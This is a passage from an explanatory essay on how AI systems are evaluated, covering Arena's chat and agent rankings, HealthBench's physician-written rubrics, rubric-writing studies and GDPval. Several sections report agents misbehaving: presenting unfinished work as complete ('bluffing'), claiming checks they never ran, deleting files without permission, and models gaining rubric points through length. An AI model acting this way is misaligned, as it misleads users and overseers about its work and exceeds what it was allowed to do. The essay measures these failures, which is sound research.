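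Another choice is how to score answers that make no claims. If one model makes true claims and its opponent makes none, they tie, but if the claims are false, the opponent wins. A model that never makes a checkable claim therefore can't lose a factual comparison, and Arena relies on voters to penalize it for being useless. This makes sense if the purpose is to discourage confident falsehoods, but it also means that a long answer full of correct information gets no more factual credit against an evasive one than a single correct sentence would.

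The choice of weight affects how real models rank because the two signals have only a weak positive correlation. Arena found that as the weight increases, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models move up or hold their position. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini move down or hold theirs, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. So one company could truthfully advertise its model as the one people prefer, while a competitor truthfully advertised its own as more accurate.

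Since July 30, 2026, Arena has also published provisional scores for new models before enough people have voted. It trained a model called AutoEval on millions of past votes to predict which of two answers a person would choose. Arena uses these predictions as votes on a new model's answers, then replaces the provisional score once enough people have voted. In a test on models released after the training data ended, Arena found a rank correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval's scores and the human-based scores. AutoEval also picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their real gap exceeded 10 points. These results are strong evidence that AutoEval can predict votes, but they don't show whether it can detect errors that voters miss, since it learned from those same voters.

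### Agent Arena: scoring a working session

Voting works less well when the answer is a website built over an hour and dozens of messages, because few people would do the same job twice just to compare two agents. On June 4, 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking, Agent Arena, in which each user works with a single agent.

Users bring their own tasks and files. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5%, followed by looking things up, planning, and work with images and video, each between 10% and 11%. The site assigns each session a random model and doesn't reveal which one. Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of easy and hard work. If users could choose, they might save the best models for their hardest problems, which would make those models look worse than they are.

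Arena then collects signals from the record of the session. The ranking began with five:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on the approve or disapprove button for a task was an approval.
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than explicit complaints.
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
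- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needed to recover from an error of its own in Bash, a program for controlling a computer with typed commands. Giving up brought an extra penalty.
- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates a model's effect compared with an average model. Leaving aside the extra weight it gives to recent sessions, the calculation is roughly

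effect of model *m* = average outcome with *m* − average outcome across all models

where every model counts equally in the second average. Suppose three models win final approval on 70%, 62% and 54% of tasks. The average is 62%, so their effects are +8, 0 and −8 points. Arena does this for every signal and then averages the effects. If the leading model's effects on the other four signals were +3, +1, −6 and −1, its overall score would be only +1. In mid-August, Claude Opus 5 led the real ranking with +12.19%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with +12.01%, on the leaderboard page that Arena (2026) published after nearly 1.8 million sessions.

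Random assignment makes the models comparable at the start of a session, but not necessarily on signals that occur only in some sessions. Arena can measure steerability only when a user corrects the agent, and the agent affects how often that happens. A strong model might finish the easy tasks without correction, so most of its corrections would come from hard tasks. A weaker model would also be corrected on easy tasks, where it could fix its mistakes quickly, so it might look more steerable. Bash recovery has the same problem because it can be measured only after an error. Button clicks are also incomplete, because a user who gives up and closes the window may not leave a verdict.

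The average is also hard to interpret. A user's approval of finished work counts as much as the agent's handling of mistyped commands, which most users would never notice if the work came out right. On November 18, 2026, Arena introduced a revised version, the Agent Arena Index, which uses a scale similar to that of its chat ratings. Confirmed success became Task Completion, tool hallucination no longer counts, and the four remaining signals have equal weights.

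Bash recovery became Bash Reliability, which Arena's help page defines in two ways. One definition counts a command as a failure if the agent caused the error. The other is based on how few retries the agent needs after an error. An agent that often mistypes commands but always fixes them immediately would score badly under the first definition and well under the second.

These details affect which model looks best and by how much. On November 22, 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and 158 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. But on Task Completion alone, Sonnet led with 1,346, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334. If the index is a plain average of four scores on the same scale, Fable must have averaged about 1,537 on the other three signals and Sonnet about 1,323. Fable's lead therefore came from praise, steerability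 or Bash errors. A buyer who cares only about finished work would have little reason to prefer it to Sonnet.

### What a satisfied user can miss

Three of the four current signals depend on how the user reacts, so they can measure only what the user notices. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If the user doesn't notice the missing work before the session ends, the agent can earn both an approval and praise.

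An assistant can mislead a user without deliberately lying. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of coding assistants, asks whether someone who reads only the assistant's prose would get a false picture when the assistant's own records contained the true one. One example is an assistant that starts a task in the background, never reads the output and reports that everything works. A user with access to the records and the patience to read them would catch this, but many people use an agent to avoid that work.

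Other failures hurt someone besides the user. The owner of a new online shop may be delighted with it and not notice that it exposes the addresses of customers, who have no vote.

On October 8, 2026, Arena published the Arena Alignment Index, a separate ranking for three of these failures: acting beyond what the user requested or permitted, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming to have completed an unfinished task. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better. Even the best models failed in serious ways, such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have carried out checks they hadn't.

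The highest scorers on the Alignment Index included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In IT之家's ordering, several OpenAI models were near the top, Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth, although versions of Fable were at or near the top of Arena's performance rankings that summer and autumn. The comparison is rough because the versions and dates differ, but a model can do well when users react to its work and less well when someone checks the record for false claims. The index also gives up part of Arena's founding idea, because Arena defines the failures in advance instead of letting users decide by vote what is wrong with an answer. Arena can therefore count a failure even if the user was happy.

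### Publishing the best of 27

All these rankings rest on the assumption that Arena treats the competing companies alike. Singh and colleagues challenged that assumption in April 2025, using data from several sources that covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Companies could test unreleased models under code names, and the study found a few large companies had done so extensively. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could try many variants and release the one that did best.

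This inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating differs from the true rating by chance, because different voters would have produced a slightly different number. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a single variant's rating is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of 27 ratings for equally good variants will on average be about two standard errors too high.

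How many points this adds depends on the number of votes. Suppose each variant receives 3,000 votes against an equally strong opponent. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or 0.9 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the standard error is roughly 6 rating points. The best of 27 variants would then gain about 13 points. With 300 votes each, it would gain about 40.

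In its published reply, Arena reported a similar gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It objected to the suggestion that private testing could add more than 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of variation. The arithmetic supports Arena, since a gain of 13 points raises the expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 52%. Such a gain can still move a model past competitors whose scores are close.

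Arena also replied that the bonus disappears as new votes come in. This is true of the part that comes from luck. If 3,000 new votes join the 3,000 from the test, about half of that part remains, and more votes shrink it further. But variants usually differ, so choosing the best one also selects for qualities that voters prefer. Arena sees this as a benefit, since companies learn which of their models people prefer. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will select for the habits of Arena's voters instead of general quality. New votes would not remove that advantage, because the new voters would have the same habits.

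In April 2025, Arena users voted on an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. People could not download that version, so the votes, though real, did not measure the model that Meta had released for download. In a statement reproduced on the blog of the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

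### The dispute over access

Companies also receive data from the battles their models appear in, which they could use to train a model to suit Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. On some days, the platform showed models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34% of battles, about ten times the maximum for the nonprofit Allen AI.

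The researchers trained models with different amounts of Arena data to measure how much it helped. When the data's share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests graded by a language model, so the result does not show the same gain with real voters. That objection is fair, but in October 2026 Arena described training image models on 5 million of its votes, together with rewards based on rubrics, which moved one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in its live image ranking. These were image models, and the rubrics may have contributed, but the result makes it hard to doubt that training on the votes can raise a model's rank.

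Some of the dispute was about definitions. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% from its own statistics. The study had used 8.9% only for fully open-source models and counted open-weight models separately. It estimated that the two groups together received 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in battles, although the platform's public code listed only 47 as retired. Of the quietly retired models, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. If the mix of requests changes after a model leaves, its old votes are no longer comparable with the new ones, but the Bradley–Terry model treats them as if they were.

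Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked for Cohere, which builds models that compete on the leaderboard, and that they began the investigation after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. The researchers had run some of Cohere's private tests for the study.

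The researchers asked Arena to publish every score permanently, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, retire open and closed models at equal rates, sample models more fairly and list every removal. Arena agreed to mark retired models, but not to limit variants or publish every private score. Instead, it promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. LMArena later added a label for this situation to its leaderboard policy.

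Arena's rules, last updated in April 2026, deal more firmly with the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A company that wants a score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the public version is different, or does not appear within two weeks of the score, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. This prevents a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but a company can still test many variants and release the one that voters like best.

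### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena has had a direct financial interest in its relations with these companies since September 2025, when it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how its users respond to different models. Constantin reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

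At the service's launch, LMArena's *New Product* promised to evaluate all models with the same method and give none preferential treatment. It also promised to keep important datasets public, reserve a sizeable share of its testing for public and open-source models, and offer flexible prices to open-weight developers and nonprofits. Arena went further in its October funding announcement, saying that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use, a role it was beginning to take on.

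Even if the ranking treated all developers equally, a developer could pay for a detailed account of what Arena's users like and adjust its next model to match, which might win that model more votes. Arena also competes with the developers it ranks. In October 2026 it released a new version of Max, a system that passes each request to one of several models, and advertised Max's performance in Agent Arena.

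Outsiders can check some of this. Singh and colleagues based much of their analysis on battle records that Arena had published. Agent sessions will be harder to publish because they can contain users' files, code and conversations.

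## HealthBench: rubrics written by physicians

An Arena user who asks about a child's fever can tell whether the answer is clear, but usually not whether it is safe to follow. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, relies on physicians for that judgement. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote grading criteria. A model judge applies those criteria to the replies of the AI system being tested.

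### Conversations, criteria and points

Most conversations are synthetic. OpenAI used a language model to generate them from lists written by physicians, then filtered them for relevance, realism and consistency, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that others came from people trying to make models fail. The person asking may be a layperson or a health worker, and the conversations are in several languages. The tested system writes the next reply in each conversation.

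Physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for clinical practice in China, reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something a reply might do and carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks whether the reply meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

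Most criteria fit only one conversation, such as a warning about a drug that this particular patient takes. Another 34 are general enough to apply to many conversations, for example whether the reply recognises an emergency and tells the person to get care. Several physicians validated each of these consensus criteria, and OpenAI publishes the 3,671 conversations they apply to as a separate test called HealthBench Consensus. It also publishes HealthBench Hard, 1,000 conversations that models found difficult. OpenAI's own scores from 2025 show how much the choice matters:

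| | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4o scores 35 points below GPT-5 thinking on the full set but only 7 points below it on the criteria that several physicians had validated. On those criteria, the smaller GPT-5 model scores slightly higher than the larger one. Nearly every model already meets the best-validated criteria, so most of the difference between models comes from criteria with less physician agreement.

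### Who sets the penalty

A reply's score is the number of points it earns divided by the positive points available:

score = (points for all criteria met, positive and negative) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a parent writes that a six-year-old has had a fever for two days and is now hard to wake. This invented rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
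| Tells the parent to get emergency help now | +10 | yes | no |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as a rash | +5 | no | yes |
| Explains in plain language what a fever does | +3 | no | yes |
| Suggests aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −8 | yes | no |

The positive criteria total 18 points. Reply A earns 10 − 8 = 2 points and scores 2/18, or 11%. Reply B earns 5 + 3 = 8 points and scores 8/18, or 44%. If the penalty for aspirin were −1, A would earn 9 points and win with 50%. A penalty of −2 would produce a tie, and B wins with any larger penalty.

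Many physicians would probably prefer A anyway, because it gets the child to a hospital, where someone can deal with the aspirin, while B asks about a rash. A rubric's author who agrees can't give emergency help 30 points, because the scale stops at 10, and would have to lower the points for everything else. As in the merger briefing, several minor criteria can together outweigh the most important one. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, although that threshold is also someone's judgment.

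It isn't obvious who should have the right to set the −8 penalty. Physicians know best how often aspirin harms feverish children and how long an unresponsive child can wait. But the penalty also determines how much risk to the family is acceptable in exchange for useful advice, which medical training doesn't settle. A company that could be sued may prefer large penalties because they encourage cautious replies, while a parent who lives a day's journey from a hospital loses most from a reply that says only to see a doctor.

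*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting some criteria more heavily than others. The objection seems right. Publishing a reason for every large penalty would at least let families and hospitals dispute the reasoning, though the size of the penalty would still be a judgment rather than a medical fact. *GAPS* derives its own rubrics from clinical guidelines, but a guideline that advises against aspirin doesn't specify how many points to deduct for recommending it.

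### Successors and current scores

OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It has 525 cases based on conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product for medical professionals. The cases cover advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and repeatedly revised each case's rubric, according to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*.

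ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional at launch, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures come from Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, a page that collects benchmark results. Physicians who wrote their own answers scored 43.7, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that these physicians had unlimited time and could search the web.

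By November 2026 the original HealthBench no longer distinguished well between models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent project that reruns medical benchmarks, tried it on eight models and dropped it for that reason. It kept HealthBench Professional and had each model answer every case eight times. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in all six named specialties, from 56.5 in pediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynecology. Claude Opus 5.5 scored from 49.3 to 67.0, and Gemini 4 Argon from 51.1 to 64.2.

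An overall score can hide large differences in particular areas. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.5 on medical understanding, close to GPT-6 Astra's 63.7, but only 21.0 on safety and ethics, where Astra scored 62.5.

### How often physicians agree

To test GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether a reply met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these verdicts. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In OpenAI's original analysis, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1.

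The second set of figures is probably lower because OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, which scores the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two. Physicians judged that replies met the criterion 77% of the time, so much of their raw agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.36 between physicians when estimated from these totals. On macro F1, a grader that always answered "met" would get about 0.44. GPT-4.1 got 0.709, and physicians compared with one another got between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the subject.

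GPT-4.1 can stand in for an average physician when grading these criteria. But when two physicians disagree about a reply, the model can match only one of them, and its grade determines the score even though the disagreement remains. The model could also consistently match the more lenient physicians and still reach a respectable level of agreement. A more informative test would check the model separately on cases where physicians agree and cases where they disagree.

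The verdicts also cover only the 34 consensus criteria, so they don't show how often physicians would agree on the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations, which produce most of the difference between models. Physicians might agree more often on those, since it is easier to check whether a reply mentions aspirin than whether it hedges appropriately. But they would be agreeing on whether a reply meets a criterion, not on whether the criterion belongs in the rubric or how many points it should carry.

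Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in how strict physicians are explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where medicine has no clear answer, about the same as the 13.2% for cases that other physicians had labelled as free of uncertainty.

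OpenAI could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing facts, such as a patient's age, to the conversations, but probably not by much, since these labels explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the apparent disagreement between physicians may exist because the same physician would grade a case differently on another day.

### What critics say and how OpenAI answers

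Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of the strongest clinical evidence, which risks making regional habits a general standard. They point to its sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases and to differences between regional guidelines. A rubric written with a Boston clinic in mind might give no points for suggesting a malaria test, which a physician in western Kenya would want early. *ClinConsensus* adds that HealthBench covers no guidelines specific to China.

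OpenAI's physicians have practised in 60 countries. The company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists failure to adapt to the local healthcare context among the faults reviewers look for, and reports that GPT-5.5 Instant showed this fault less often than physicians did. But the physicians' range of experience doesn't guarantee diverse cases. *InclusionMed* could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in the five benchmarks it examined, which include HealthBench Professional, and 318 of those 338 were set in the United States.

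Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a dated clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence. This would work well for drug doses, but it would help less with how much to hedge or whether to ask another question before giving advice, since trials rarely address these. Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the wording of the consensus criteria. By majority vote, about 70% of the wording expressed a judgement about how a reply ought to be, rather than a fact or a procedure. The models agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that guidelines could replace only part of the physicians' opinions.

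Nobody knows whether people who follow high-scoring replies become healthier. Most HealthBench patients are fictional, so researchers can't track their health. Mutisya and colleagues want to use real patients' later outcomes to revise the criteria. OpenAI has offered two substitutes for outcome data. It monitors real conversations and found that the share of health replies flagged for a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. It also had physicians answer representative questions, and a separate panel of physicians compared their answers with those from its models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians'.

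The panel is better evidence than the rubric scores because it shows that the models' lead over physicians doesn't come only from how rubrics count points. GPT-4.1 and o3 had already outscored physicians on HealthBench in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, but busy physicians may simply have written shorter answers that met fewer criteria. The panel's judgments are still professional opinions about text, and a patient may ignore a reply even if it is accurate, complete and well written.

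OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the results. It organised the work, supplied the grader and sells some of the products the test ranks, and it released HealthBench Professional alongside the product that ranked first on it. It uses its physicians' feedback to help define the test and to improve ChatGPT. Its models could therefore learn what these physicians value without seeing a test question, an advantage other developers lack.

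In its defence, OpenAI published the tests, so *InclusionMed* could run them without OpenAI's help. It also chose cases for HealthBench Professional partly because they were difficult for its own models, which should have lowered its scores relative to other developers'. In *InclusionMed*'s independent results, GPT-6 Astra leads on HealthBench Professional but comes fourth in the combined index of five benchmarks, behind models from Google and Anthropic. On the three tests in which agents carry out medical, research or administrative work, it averages 36.1, against 46.1 for Claude Fable 5.1. This pattern would appear if HealthBench Professional favoured OpenAI's models, but also if GPT-6 Astra were better at giving advice than at carrying out tasks.

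### Who can write a rubric

Physicians are expensive, and a language model can write a rubric in seconds. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested whether that works. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about topics such as coding, science and safety, with a record of which answer people preferred. Expert annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each request without seeing the answers. Model judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one:

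| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between the last two columns is 27 points for DeepSeek and 22 to 28 points across all seven judges tested. More computing time did not close it. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed near 57% when it used up to 32 of its own rubrics, but two questions from the human rubric raised it to 75.4%.

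In one example, a user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and failed the one that asked for the rate. The corresponding mistake in medicine would be to reward an answer that confidently gave a dose without knowing the patient's weight.

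These accuracies would be higher on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so a judge without a rubric could do worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues also counted 54% to 76% of the models' criteria as hallucinations, meaning that they matched nothing in the human rubric, but some may have been sensible points the annotators hadn't considered. The main result doesn't depend on this label, because it is based on which answer the judge chose.

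A study from RAND, a US research organisation, approached the problem from the other side by starting with rubrics that experts had already written. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways for a model to apply them. The simplest puts the experts' rubric into a single prompt. In the others, a model rewrites the rubric first, grades one criterion at a time, splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or uses a prompt that software has tuned on synthetic examples. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' grades as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better:

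| Method | Student essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology questions | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric, one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| One criterion at a time | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt tuned on synthetic examples | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

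The simplest method was best or nearly best in every case. Rewriting made little difference for essays but more than quadrupled the error for harmful requests. Grading one criterion at a time, as HealthBench does, helped some smaller models with the biology questions but had no consistent advantage. GPT-4.1, given the experts' rubric, came closer to the experts' essay grades than three administrative assistants did, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

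RAND mostly tested how to apply a rubric, while *RubricBench* tested who should write it, but both suggest that models can apply experts' criteria fairly well and lose accuracy when they invent or rewrite them. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the gap may have narrowed. Newer evidence comes from *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents review proposed designs for software such as Linux. Three models extracted the benchmark's criteria from discussions in which the software's maintainers had criticised each design. Human reviewers then changed or removed 412 of the 1,709 criteria, or 24%. They left the rest unchanged, but these models could copy from experts instead of working out for themselves what mattered.

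### The good answer that nobody anticipated

A reply earns no points for noticing a dangerous interaction between two of the patient's medicines if no criterion mentions it, and it loses no points for inventing one.

*SLR-Eval* had to address this explicitly, because an agent can criticise a design in ways its reviewers never considered. One of its tasks concerns Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many computers. Suppose two programs each need four graphics processors and only four are free. The proposed design could give two to each, and both would wait forever. The original reviewers noticed this problem, so an agent that notices it gets credit. An agent that contradicts something the reviewers agreed on loses points. If an agent points out a security flaw nobody had mentioned, the benchmark doesn't judge that comment, so the agent gets neither credit nor a penalty.

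Each criterion counts as +1 if the agent satisfies it, −1 if the agent contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The score is the weighted average of these values. With weights of 2, 1 and 3, an agent that satisfies the first and third criteria and doesn't mention the second gets (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.83. The penalty discourages agents from listing every objection they can think of. Grok 4.6 at high effort contradicted the reviewers about twice per task, which lowered its score from 0.304 to 0.223.

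These criteria were also easier for judges to apply than HealthBench's were for physicians. Judges usually only had to decide whether the agent had made the same point as the reviewers. Two people agreed on 89.6% of verdicts, and a single model verdict agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time on average.

Leaving a comment unjudged is more honest than calling it wrong, but the agent still gets no credit for it. An agent that found three serious flaws the maintainers had overlooked, and none of the ones they had discussed, would score zero. HealthBench also gives no points for content its rubrics don't cover. A benchmark's creators could send a sample of the unjudged comments to experts and add the good ones to the rubric, but they would then have to regrade every earlier agent.

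### When the rubric becomes the reward

Developers can also use rubrics to train models. The model writes several replies to the same message, a judge scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If the training included the parent's message about the feverish child, a penalty of −8 would push the model towards reply B and a penalty of −1 towards reply A, so the choice of penalty would affect the replies real parents get.

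Gaps in a rubric also do more harm in training than in evaluation, where a model gains undeserved points only if it happens to write replies that the rubric overrates. Training rewards those replies when they occur, so the model writes them more often. Training on the models' own rubric for the savings question would teach a model to invent interest rates.

A model can easily gain points by writing longer replies, because a reply that mentions more things will meet more criteria. On HealthBench Professional, switching from low to medium verbosity added about 1,300 characters per answer and 3.9 points to the score. The length adjustment in OpenAI's scoring removed most of that gain. The extra length came from a setting rather than from training, but training on the unadjusted score would also reward longer answers.

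In RAND's last method, the software adjusted GPT-4.1's grading prompt to minimise errors on synthetic examples. On the real replies to harmful requests, the tuned prompt's error was almost five times that of the experts' unaltered rubric. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompt had adapted to peculiarities of the synthetic examples. A model that trains on an imperfect rubric can fail in the same way, by adapting to the rubric's peculiarities.

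A developer who sees only the rubric score can't tell whether a system's medical advice has improved or has only come to fit the rubric better. Successive versions of a system called MDIA rose from 52.2 to 62.7 on HealthBench Professional, higher than ChatGPT for Clinicians at launch, and either explanation could account for the gain. To find out which is right, a developer could ask physicians who have not seen the rubric to compare answers from before and after, much as OpenAI's panel compared its older and newer models. If the physicians saw no improvement, the higher score would have come from fitting the rubric.

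## GDPval: professionals compare finished work

OpenAI's panel of physicians compared whole answers, so it could credit a good point that no rubric mentioned. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the same idea to 44 occupations, from lawyers to order clerks. A professional judges which of two finished pieces of work is better, one by a model and one by an expert in the field, without being told who made which.

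### Choosing the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from gross domestic product. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. To identify computer-based occupations, OpenAI had GPT-4o label every task in a US government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, as they did for registered nurses.

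Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. General and operations managers earn $477 billion of that, and concierges earn $1.8 billion. The full benchmark has 30 tasks for each occupation (1,320 in all), and the public set used for the launch results has five for each (220 in all). A concierge's task counts as much as a manager's, so the score is not weighted by economic value.

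People from each occupation wrote the tasks, based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request and the expert's own finished work, which the model never sees. About two thirds of the tasks come with reference files, such as spreadsheets, design drawings or recordings. The model has to return finished files, such as a slide deck or a PDF. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

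At least three people reviewed each task, and one of them had to confirm that a colleague in the same occupation could complete it with the material provided. OpenAI recruited most reviewers from the task writers, so both groups may share the same idea of a good task.

### A stage plot for a touring band

The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces one of the public tasks. The model acts as a touring band's sound technician and must draw a stage plot, a plan that each venue receives before the band arrives.

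The band has five members. The two lead singers listen through earpieces, so each of their microphone signals has to be split, with one copy for the earpieces and one for the venue's mixing desk. They also want to hear their voices from wedges, which are speakers on the stage floor. The drummer sings without earpieces and wants a wedge at about ten o'clock that carries both lead singers' voices. The guitarist and bass player don't sing. The guitarist wants guitar in the wedge, and the bass player wants a little bass in the wedge and a microphone for banter. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, and each needs a DI box to connect it to the desk. The request places the bass amplifier at stage right and the guitar amplifier at stage left, and lists the parts of the drum kit.

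The model must return a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom and an icon for every piece of equipment. It must label each player's microphone and wedge, number the wedges counterclockwise from stage right, and print numbered input and output lists at the top. It can leave out additional microphones for drums and instruments because the venues will handle those.

A sound technician could check much of this with a rubric. Stage right is the performers' right as they face the audience, so the bass belongs on the left of the page, and a plan without the accordion's DI box is wrong. Other faults are harder to list in advance, such as a plan that is complete but so crowded that a stagehand misreads it in a dark hall. The grader decides how much that matters compared with a missing box, without having to express the difference as a number.

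Graders work in the occupation concerned. They receive the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then rank the deliverables and explain their ranking. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. At launch, each model attempted every public task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders could sometimes guess the source of a deliverable from its style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude tended to write in the first person, or because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

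### What the professionals preferred

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the launch results, where graders rated its work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had chosen the tasks and hired the graders, so a competitor's win is some evidence that OpenAI didn't design the test to favour its own models. Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

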